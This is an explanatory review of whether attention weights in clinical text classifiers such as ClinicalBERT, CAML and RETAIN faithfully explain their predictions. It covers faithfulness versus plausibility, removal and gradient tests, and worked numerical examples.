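# Attention weights and medical-ontology relevance as explanations of clinical text classifiers

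## How a clinical text classifier uses attention, and what counts as an explanation

A clinical text classifier makes a prediction from the notes doctors and nurses write about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a billing code or the chance that the patient will die in hospital. Many of these models compute attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Each weight belongs to one word or other position in the note and sets how much that position counts in the summary from which the model predicts. Developers often display the weights as highlighting over the text, and clinicians will naturally take the highlighting as the reason for the prediction. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether it shows the reason.

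*From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers published between 2018 and 2022. Attention was the most common explanation method, appearing in 11 papers. Only three of the 42 papers included a dedicated evaluation of their explanations.

Hospital readmission is a typical case. In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) trained a language model on hospital notes and then adapted it to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Using discharge summaries, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.714, which means it ranked a patient who was readmitted above one who was not about 71% of the time. To show how a user might interpret the model, the team plotted some of its attention weights for a representative sentence about a man with heart failure, fluid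 overload and sepsis. The words "chronic" and "acute" stood out, and the team remarked that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor of readmission.

Such a plot may mean that "chronic" raised the predicted risk, or only that the model drew information from that position, with an effect on the risk that the plot does not show. Doctors may also find the plot convincing simply because they already know that chronic illness brings people back to hospital. To tell these possibilities apart, we need some detail about the notes, how attention is calculated, and what "explanation" means.

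### Notes, codes and ontologies

A discharge summary is a narrative account of why a patient came to the hospital, what happened during the stay, and what should happen next. It is usually long. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 1,485 tokens (roughly, words) per summary in one large collection. The text is full of misspellings, non-standard abbreviations and material irrelevant to any given prediction.

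That collection came from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of research databases built from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers critical care patients from 2001 to 2012 and also supplied the notes for ClinicalBERT. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospitalizations between 2008 and 2022. A companion release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries, with three underscores replacing each piece of identifying information. Notes differ between institutions, so the ClinicalBERT team advises hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it.

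Hospitals also attach codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each stay. This is called medical coding, and the codes are used for billing, auditing and research. The code E11.9, for example, stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) gives "type 2 diabetes", "T2DM" and "Diabetes II" as wordings in a note that might support it. The older ICD-9 has over 15,000 codes, and the American diagnosis and procedure versions of ICD-10 together have over 140,000. MIMIC records which codes a stay received, but the standard data do not mark which sentence justified each one. Much of the appeal of attention in medical coding is that the weights seem to provide this information without extra annotation.

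ICD is a hierarchy in which E11.9 sits under E11 (type 2 diabetes), which sits under diabetes in general. This makes it a simple medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of medical concepts and their relations. SNOMED CT is a much more detailed one, meant for recording clinical data across specialties and sites. It includes tables of concepts, descriptions and relationships, along with mappings to ICD (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT February 2026 International Edition*, 2026). The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), joins many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. Its first release of 2026 has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 sources (NLM, 2026). Some researchers have tied attention weights to these networks of concepts, hoping to make the weights easier to interpret.

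### From words to a prediction

The simplest design puts one attention layer on top of an encoder, the part of the model that turns words into vectors. The notation here largely follows *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019).

Take a note of *T* words. The model looks up a vector for each word, and the encoder converts these into a new series of vectors, $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one per position. The attention layer then gives each position a score, $s_t$, by comparing its vector with a query vector $Q$. In question answering, $Q$ would represent the question. A classifier has no separate question, so learned parameters can take its place. Two ways of scoring are common:

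$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q) \quad \text{(additive)}$$

$$s_t = \frac{h_t \cdot Q}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{(scaled dot product)}$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and $m$ is the length of the vectors. Scores can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{s_j}}$$

Every weight depends on every score, because all the scores appear in the denominator. If one word's score rises, the weights of all the others fall. The model next adds up the position vectors in proportion to their weights, and a final layer converts the sum into a probability:

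$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The vector $\theta$ is learned as well, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the sum is linear, the quantity inside the sigmoid splits into one term per position:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Each position's contribution is therefore its attention weight multiplied by $\theta \cdot h_t$, the unweighted effect of its vector on the output. A highlight based on attention weights shows only the first factor.

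### A three-word example

Suppose a model estimates the chance of readmission after heart failure from a note reduced to three words, "discharged", "alone" and "furosemide" (a diuretic that doctors often prescribe for heart failure). The numbers are invented.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Push on the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discharged | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| alone | 1 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.73 |
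| furosemide | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 1.07, and the sigmoid of 1.07 is about 0.74, so the model predicts a 74% chance of readmission. An attention highlight would be darkest on "discharged", which has two thirds of the attention weight, but that word contributes less than a third of the sum, and "alone" contributes the rest.

Attention weights also don't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted chance. If "alone" had a push of −3, its attention weight would still be 0.245 and the highlighting would look the same, but the predicted chance would drop to about 40%. Some other methods do show direction, such as the heatmaps described in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021), which use one color for words that raise the output and another for words that suppress it. Attention weights are never negative, so they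 can't be displayed that way without further information.

None of this proves that attention misleads in practice. If the pushes in a trained model were all positive and of similar size, the weights would rank the words correctly. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

The example also makes the encoder simpler than most real ones by letting each vector stand for a single word, as it would if the encoder processed words one at a time. A convolutional network mixes each word with its neighbors, and a bidirectional LSTM passes information along the whole note in both directions, so the vector at "alone" may also carry information from "lives" or "not" elsewhere in the sentence. The attention weights apply to these vectors, but the highlighting appears on the words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, consider this mixing of information between words a likely reason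 why attention weights often fail as explanations.

### One set of weights per code, and attention inside a transformer

A model for medical coding has thousands of predictions to make from the same note, and the evidence for diabetes is seldom the evidence for pneumonia. Label-wise attention gives each code $\ell$ its own set of weights. In CAML, the coding model of Mullenbach and colleagues, the steps are:

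$$\alpha_\ell = \text{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell) \qquad v_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell,n} h_n \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell + b_\ell)$$

$H$ holds the encoder's vectors for all *N* positions. The learned vector $u_\ell$ determines how the weight for code $\ell$ is distributed across these positions, and another learned vector, $\beta_\ell$, determines how the resulting summary affects that code's probability. As in the three-word example, a high weight under the diabetes code marks a place the prediction drew on heavily, but it doesn't show whether the text there counted for or against the code, which depends on $\beta_\ell$. In its best-performing configuration, CAML's encoder covers ten words at a time, so each weight applies to a short phrase.

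Later coding models changed the encoder but kept the general scheme. Li and colleagues describe two of them. LAAT uses a bidirectional LSTM and adds a tanh step to the scoring. PLM-ICD puts LAAT's attention layer on top of a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text.

A transformer has attention of its own on the inside, and this works differently. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, by multiplying its current vector by three learned matrices. Each token's query is compared with every token's key, and the resulting weights determine how the values combine into that token's next vector:

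$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. ClinicalBERT has 12 layers with 12 such mechanisms in each, or 144 in all. For an input of the maximum length, 512 tokens, that comes to about 38 million attention weights. None of them feeds the prediction directly. The classifier uses only the final vector of an extra token placed in front of the text, and a weight from an early layer can affect that vector only through everything the later layers do.

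The readmission plot showed only one of ClinicalBERT's 144 attention mechanisms. Another might have given more weight to different words, and the plot doesn't show how much either one affected the predicted risk. ClinicalBERT also splits long records into pieces, predicts from each piece, and then combines the highest and the average probability, so a word can dominate the attention in a piece that barely affected the final prediction. In a model with a single attention layer above an encoder, by contrast, the note can affect the output only through the weighted sum, and each position has one weight per label. The case for treating attention weights as explanations is strongest for these models, and most of the dispute is about them.

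### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of the qualities people want from an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses these definitions.

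An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. A cardiologist would probably accept a highlight on "furosemide" in the three-word note, since the drug suggests a patient with fluid overload. But the word contributed nothing to the 74%, so the highlight would be plausible but unfaithful to the model. Now suppose another model has learned to associate readmission with a heading in one ward's note template, and a highlight correctly picks out that heading. A clinician would find the highlight absurd, but it would be faithful, and anyone checking the model before use would very much want to see it.

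Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its prediction. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home is in much the same position. A plausible but unfaithful highlight could make a bad prediction look well founded.

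The distinction also limits what counts as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. When physicians rate highlights as informative, or researchers measure how much highlights overlap with evidence spans marked by experts, they are assessing plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reasoned.

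Testing faithfulness directly is harder, since nobody has the model's true reasoning written down to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

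They do not endorse these, and the third fails even in the three-word example, where removing one word changes the weights of the other two. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find a place where it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. A highlight might then be faithful enough for one coding model but not for another.

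### Measuring what the model used

Gradient importance is one common yardstick. It measures how much the output changes when the representation of an input word changes slightly. Jain and Wallace compute it as the absolute value of a derivative,

$$g_t = \left| \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

where $x_t$ is the input for the word at position *t*, and they hold the attention weights fixed while doing so. In the three-word example, if each word's vector grows in proportion to its input, gradient importance comes to about 0.06 for "discharged", 0.14 for "alone" and 0 for "furosemide". That is the order of the contributions, and it differs from the order of the attention weights. Gradients describe only small changes, however, and Jain and Wallace themselves say that such measures are not enough to interpret a neural model. A mismatch between gradients and attention is a reason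 for doubt about attention and falls short of a refutation.

Removal tests make a larger change. They delete the highlighted text, or keep only that text, and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives its predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted part. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

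$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are gone, and a large drop suggests that the model needed them. Sufficiency is the drop when *only* the highlighted words remain. Confusingly, a low number is the good result here, since it means that the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. For the three-word note, with an encoder that treats each word separately, highlighting one word at a time gives:

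| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discharged | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| alone | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| furosemide | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

"Alone" is the best highlight on both measures. "Discharged" made a positive contribution of 0.33, yet deleting it raises the probability from 0.74 to 0.90, because the softmax shifts most of the weight from "discharged" to "alone", which has the stronger push. The two measures can disagree because removal involves a new computation on an altered note, while contribution describes the one that took place.

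Attention weights are graded, so anyone running a removal test must first decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take the top-scoring words, up to the average length of the evidence people marked in the same dataset, or run the test on the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

One of their experiments on medical text shows that attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. The model read an article about a randomized trial and had to decide whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not significantly changed some outcome. Attention weights matched the evidence marked by human annotators far better than chance, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.506 against 0.014 for random scores. But deleting the words with the most attention barely changed the model's output, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.002, about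 the same as for random scores. The model did poorly on the task (an F1 score of 0.429), so the result may not hold for a better one.

Li and colleagues apply both measures to medical coding, but record the loss in a performance score such as precision instead of the drop in one probability. This is convenient when a note has many codes. However, precision depends on the codes that human coders assigned, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human answers in tests of faithfulness, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

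Developers can also inflate both measures without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a method that relies on detecting when a text has been cut. On the same trial-reading task, the method raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Removal tests are therefore most trustworthy on models that nobody has tuned to pass them.

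## The case that attention weights explain clinical predictions

The first argument for reading attention weights as explanations is that the model uses them to compute its prediction. Some other methods rely on an approximation of the model. LIME, which Jin and colleagues count among the most popular in medicine, fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior around a single input, so its explanation is only as good as the fit. In a model with a single attention layer above the encoder, a position with a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum behind the prediction, unless its vector is extremely large. A clinician can therefore use the weights to identify positions that contributed little or nothing to that sum.

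Attention weights also require no extra computation, because the model already produces them for every prediction. Gradient importance needs a second pass back through the network, and a removal test needs a new run for each deletion. This difference matters in medical coding, where a discharge summary in MIMIC-III carries about 16 codes on average and each needs its own explanation. Mullenbach and colleagues kept their attention design simple partly because it had to scale to thousands of codes.

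Supporters can also point to many cases where the largest weights fall on the words a clinician would have picked.

### Finding the sentence behind a code

Baumel, Nassour-Kassis and colleagues (2017) made this case early and confidently in *Multi-Label Classification of Patient Notes*. Their discharge summaries from MIMIC-III averaged 1,947 tokens in 112 sentences, too long for a recurrent network to process efficiently as one sequence, so they built a two-level model. The lower level uses attention to combine the words of each sentence into one vector, and its word weights are the same for every code. The upper level runs over these sentence vectors with separate attention weights for each code.

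In the team's example for the heart failure code, the sentence with the most attention weight reported congestive heart failure and the patient's ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat). The word with the most weight in that sentence was "failure". The team wrote that attention gives "full transparency for classification decisions".

Baumel and colleagues also used the weights to study the model's mistakes. The model wrongly assigned one note a code for degenerative brain disease, and the highlighted sentence was "alzheimer's dementia." The patient did have dementia, but the note listed it under past medical history. Many other false positives came from the same part of the notes, which suggested that the model needed information about section headings. In another case, the model missed a code for cellulitis, a skin infection, although the sentence with the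 most weight for that code mentioned cellulitis of the right leg. The error therefore seemed to come from the final classification step. They found such missed codes hard to trace in a convolutional network without attention.

A developer analyzing errors needs less from attention weights than a clinician at the bedside does, because the developer can treat the highlighted text as a lead, change the model and see whether the errors go away. Baumel and colleagues proposed a model that uses the structure of the note but did not build it, so their explanation of the errors remains a reasonable guess. The weights fall far short of "full transparency", since they don't show whether text counted for or against a prediction, and they apply to vectors that may mix information from neighboring sentences.

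### RETAIN and the contribution of each code

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) had already dealt with much of this difficulty by changing the model. The model uses structured records instead of text. Each doctor's visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, averaging about three codes, and the model predicts a later event such as a diagnosis of heart failure.

In a common attention model, the recurrent network comes before the attention layer, so the vector for one visit may already contain information from others. Choi and colleagues reversed the arrangement. Their visit vectors come from a plain sum, and the recurrent networks only produce the weights. The calculation for a single disease runs as follows:

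1. The model represents visit *j* as $x_j$, a list with a 1 for every code the visit contains and a 0 for every other code. Multiplying by a learned matrix gives the visit vector, $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. This is the sum of one learned vector for each code present.
2. A recurrent network runs through the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each one an attention weight, $\alpha_j$. These weights sum to one.
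3. A second recurrent network, also running backward, gives each visit a vector $\beta_j$, with a number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of $v_j$.
4. The model combines everything and makes its prediction:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(\beta_j \odot v_j) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top c + b)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Choi and colleagues call $\alpha$ visit-level attention and $\beta$ variable-level attention, although the entries of $\beta$ can be negative and need not sum to one.

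Because $v_j$ is a sum over codes, the quantity inside the sigmoid also splits into one term per code per visit, plus the constant $b$. The term for code *k* in visit *j* is its contribution:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \; w^\top\!\left(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right) x_{j,k}$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the learned vector for code *k*. Suppose a visit has an attention weight of 0.5 and contains two codes, one for an irregular heartbeat and one for a drug that treats it. If the rest of the formula comes to 2.2 for the heartbeat code and −1.1 for the drug, their contributions are 1.1 and −0.55. A display of attention weights would show 0.5 for the visit as a whole. It would give no hint that one code raised the predicted risk and the other lowered it. Choi and colleagues make the same point about their own model: $\alpha$ shows which visit was influential "but not why".

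RETAIN's contributions belong to codes that someone entered in the record, unlike those in a text model with an LSTM encoder, which belong to positions whose vectors mix many words. RETAIN's contributions also have a sign, and with the constant they add up exactly to the quantity that determines the prediction. Jin and colleagues object that RETAIN's attention weights reflect the importance of intermediate representations, not of the inputs. They are right about $\alpha$, but the contribution formula addresses much of the objection.

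The path from input to output is linear only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, and both depend on the visits. Choi and colleagues' own case study shows the effect in a patient they selected, who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis, and finally heart failure. The old skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When the team added codes for two kinds of drug used to treat the irregular heartbeat, the risk fell to 21.7%. The drug codes had negative contributions, but the contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat in the last visit also shrank. A contribution therefore describes exactly what the model added up for this record, but doesn't predict what would happen if the code were missing.

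RETAIN was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. On a test of heart failure prediction drawn from 3,884 patients with the disease and 28,903 without, its area under the ROC curve was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for the recurrent network and 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of codes. RETAIN could also use the order of events. When the team reversed the patient's visits, so that the heart problems came first, the predicted risk dropped to 9.0%. The evidence that its explanations make medical sense is much weaker, since it comes from this one patient and no panel of doctors rated the results.

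### CAML and the physician's ratings

Mullenbach and colleagues put attention to a more systematic test in medical coding. They designed CAML on the assumption that the evidence for a code often sits in a short snippet, which could be anywhere in the note. A convolutional encoder suits this well. At each position *n* it computes

$$h_n = g(W_c * x_{n:n+k-1} + b_c)$$

where $x_{n:n+k-1}$ stands for the vectors of *k* neighboring words, $W_c$ is a learned filter that slides along the note, $b_c$ is a learned constant and $g$ is a nonlinear function. Because each $h_n$ depends on those *k* words and on nothing else in the note, a highlight in CAML has a definite location, which a highlight over an LSTM or a transformer does not.

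A standard convolutional network then keeps only the largest value of each feature, wherever it occurred, and uses the result for every code. CAML replaces this step with label-wise attention. On the full set of 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III, its precision@8 was 0.71, meaning that human coders had assigned 71% of the eight codes it scored highest for a note. Its micro-F1, which balances precision and recall over all pairs of notes and codes, was 0.54. The standard network scored 0.58 and 0.42, despite having more parameters. On only the 50 most common codes, the standard network did slightly better, so the benefit of attention seems to depend on the task. Still, the full-code result counts against the common belief that a model must give up accuracy to become explainable.

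To evaluate the explanations, the team drew a random sample of 100 predicted codes and, for each code, showed a physician one snippet from each of four methods. Each snippet was the four-word sequence the method scored highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician did not know which method produced each snippet. He selected every snippet that he felt adequately explained the code's presence, and he could mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

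The four methods selected their snippets differently. For CAML, the team took the position with the largest attention weight for the code. For the standard convolutional network, they worked out which sequences had supplied the largest feature values and how much those features counted toward the code. For logistic regression, they added up the coefficients of the words. Text similarity used no prediction model. It compared every four-word sequence in the note with the official description of the code and returned the closest match.

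| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Text similarity to the code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML did better than the other two trained models, and its snippets were often good. For the code "aneurysm of other visceral artery", it picked out a passage about treatment for a pseudoaneurysm in a branch of the hepatic artery, which the physician judged informative. But it did no better overall than text similarity. Mullenbach and colleagues do not say whether the first column includes the second, but the two methods score about the same either way. A difference of two snippets in 100, judged by one person, is too small to show which is better.

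The comparison somewhat favored text similarity, because the team left out the pairs for which that method found no snippet. These were about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set, and nothing in their notes resembled the code's description. Matching words can also select a badly wrong passage. For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", text similarity returned a passage saying that the systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery was normal. CAML also missed, returning a passage about a leaking mitral valve. Logistic regression found "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative.

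The tie weakens the ratings as evidence that attention explains CAML's predictions. Text similarity can't be faithful to CAML, because it selects snippets without using CAML at all. Yet the physician found its snippets just as informative as CAML's. He was judging plausibility, meaning whether the text supported a code, and couldn't tell whether CAML had relied on that text. Nobody in this study deleted the highlighted words to see whether the predictions changed, though other researchers later ran such tests.

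### A more modest claim

Writing after the debate over attention's faithfulness had begun, Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text* that attention gives plausible reasons that are useful in practice, even if it does not fully represent the model's behavior. Their model uses a patient's notes to predict sepsis or death in intensive care. It contains a transformer, but they found it unclear how to get reasons out of its many attention mechanisms, so they added one separate attention layer over the sentences.

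They then tested how well a physician could predict mortality from the highlighted sentences alone. The physician read each patient's sentences one at a time and could stop at any point to predict whether the patient had died. The predictions were right for 82.7% of 255 patients, and the correct ones took about four sentences on average. Accuracy was much higher for patients who survived (96.3%) than for those who died (69.2%). In a second task, with other patients, the physician rated 72.2% of the highlighted sentences, and 80% of the first four, as helpful for understanding a mortality prediction.

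This is better evidence of usefulness than a few attractive examples. It resembles a sufficiency test, but it shows only whether the highlighted text was enough for the physician, and the model might have needed different text. The physician saw no sentences chosen by another method, so we can't tell how much the attention weights added. Feng and colleagues also included only patients whose outcome the model had predicted correctly, which leaves out the wrong predictions, where a convincing highlight could do the most harm.

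### From sentence weights to a risk score

Recent clinical papers often make stronger claims. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (Paolo, Greco and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the Italian records of 231 patients with advanced lung cancer. The model keeps only medical terms of 25 kinds, such as drugs, tumor stages and other illnesses. Attention combines these terms into sentence vectors, then combines those into one vector for the patient. Another neural network uses that vector to predict the risk of death over time.

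In the team's main example, the model gave a patient an 86% risk of dying within 29 months. They write that the score is "primarily attributed" to the patient's other illnesses, including a heart attack and a leaking aortic valve, and to certain drugs. They base this on the high attention weights, 0.081 and 0.069, of the sentences that mention them.

The patient vector is a weighted average, and those two weights add up to 0.15, so about 85% of the weight lay on other sentences. In RETAIN one could calculate whether the heart attack raised or lowered the risk score, and by how much. Here the patient vector passes through further nonlinear layers, so no simple formula divides the 86% among the sentences. The heart attack may well have mattered a great deal to the prediction, but the attention weights alone don't establish that.

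Paolo and colleagues checked their attention weights more thoroughly than many teams do. When they replaced both attention layers with a plain average, the model became worse at ranking patients by risk, and its concordance index fell from 0.639 to 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. The weighting as a whole therefore matters to the predictions, but this does not show that the sentence with the largest weight drives a given patient's score. They also retrained the model on shuffled survival data and found that the two sets of attention weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.578. They consider this a substantial difference, but the number is hard to interpret because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated sets will usually have a similarity well above zero.

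Four experts then rated their agreement with the highlighting in four patients' reports from 0 to 4. Paolo and colleagues report an overall agreement of 67.2%, which is what 43 out of a possible 64 points would give and would put the average rating between "neutral" and "agree". The experts wanted more weight on the diagnosis and on descriptions of CT and MRI scans. The team replied that nearly all the patients had the same diagnosis, so it could not help the model tell them apart. This is a good answer, because there can be sound statistical reasons for a model to ignore what a doctor considers most important.

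Other recent papers rely on the weights with less checking. *Structured Information Matters* (2025), on a coding model that adds a graph of facts about the patient, shades the text by attention weight and treats two examples as strong evidence of "high-quality explanations". *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, on a Norwegian coding model, takes high attention on terms such as "Crohn disease" in an invented note as a sign that they matter to the model's decisions. *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, on patients in Tanzania, defines attention scores as the relative importance of each token.

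Reviewers of the field have warned for years against treating attention weights as a measure of contribution. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "would caution against the direct interpretation of attention" in this way in medicine. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write that "Attention weights are not feature importance scores". They call the confusion common in clinical AI and cite Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. They still see value in attention over brain-wave recordings, where the weights in one model of anesthetic depth matched what physiologists already knew, though this is again evidence of plausibility.

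Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, note that assessments of explanations often check only whether they look reasonable. They still recommend models like RETAIN "with clear attention maps" for records that unfold over time. RETAIN is a sensible choice, but a map of its visit weights would leave out $\beta$ and the code vectors, which are needed to work out what each code contributed.

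## The case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Most of the clinical teams described so far looked at a trained model's weights and judged whether they made sense. Jain and Wallace instead compared the weights with other measures of importance, and then changed the weights to see whether the prediction changed too. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, two things should be true:

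- The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, such as gradient importance.
- Different weights should produce a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights have as good a claim to explain the prediction as the original ones.

They tested this on ten English datasets, including two from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The diabetes task was to classify whether a summary carried the ICD-9 code for diabetes, which 319 of the 1,614 test summaries did. In the anemia task, every patient had anemia, and the model distinguished acute from chronic cases. The summaries averaged about 1,900 tokens in the diabetes task and 2,200 in the anemia task. The main model, a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer, performed reasonably well, with F1 scores of 0.79 on diabetes and 0.92 on anemia. For comparison, they trained a model with a projection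 encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, without using the rest of the note.

### Comparing attention with other measures

The first test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the attention weights and the prediction, $\hat{y}$.
2. Calculate the gradient importance of each word, holding the attention weights fixed.
3. Delete one word at a time, run the whole model again, and record how much the prediction changes. This is leave-one-out importance.
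4. Rank the words by attention weight, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance, and compare the rankings.

For step 3, Jain and Wallace measure the change as the total variation distance (TVD) between the two sets of class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} \left| \hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i} \right|$$

For a yes-or-no prediction, this is simply the change in the probability of "yes". For step 4 they use Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of words. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, then for a text of *T* words without ties

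$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

In the three-word note from earlier, how well the attention weights agree with word importance depends on how importance is measured. Attention ranks "discharged" first, "alone" second and "furosemide" third. Gradient importance puts "alone" ahead of "discharged", so one pair in three is out of order and τ is 0.33. Deleting "discharged", "alone" and "furosemide" one at a time changes the probability by 0.16, 0.14 and 0.02 respectively, which matches the attention ranking, so τ is 1.

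These are the average correlations for the two medical tasks:

| Task and class | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Projection encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, negative | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

For the LSTM, roughly 70% of word pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The correlation was statistically significant for every summary, but in a text of 2,000 words even a weak correlation will be significant. Agreement was much higher for the projection encoder on the same notes. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because it mixes information between words.

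### How much a weak correlation proves

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the true importance of a word, and they admit that judging how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They also acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. This noise could be considerable in clinical notes. A summary of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million word pairs. If ten words receive most of the attention, only about 1% of the pairs include any of them, and the other 99% consist of words that a reader of the heatmap would ignore.

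Jain and Wallace answer that such noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet on average those two measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention weights, by more than 0.2 on the τ scale. Noise alone would also not explain why the projection encoder did better. Both are good points, but they show only that attention is worse than the alternatives at ranking *all* the words. Jain and Wallace concede that attention could still agree with the alternatives about the few words at the top.

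Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, repeated the comparison of attention weights with gradients using Pearson's correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores and so gives the few large ones more influence. For an ordinary LSTM, the average correlation was 0.65 on diabetes and 0.63 on anemia. These values don't contradict the lower values of τ, because the two kinds of correlation are on different scales, but they suggest that attention and gradients often give high scores to some of the same words. The correlations were lower (0.55 on diabetes and 0.43 on anemia) for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

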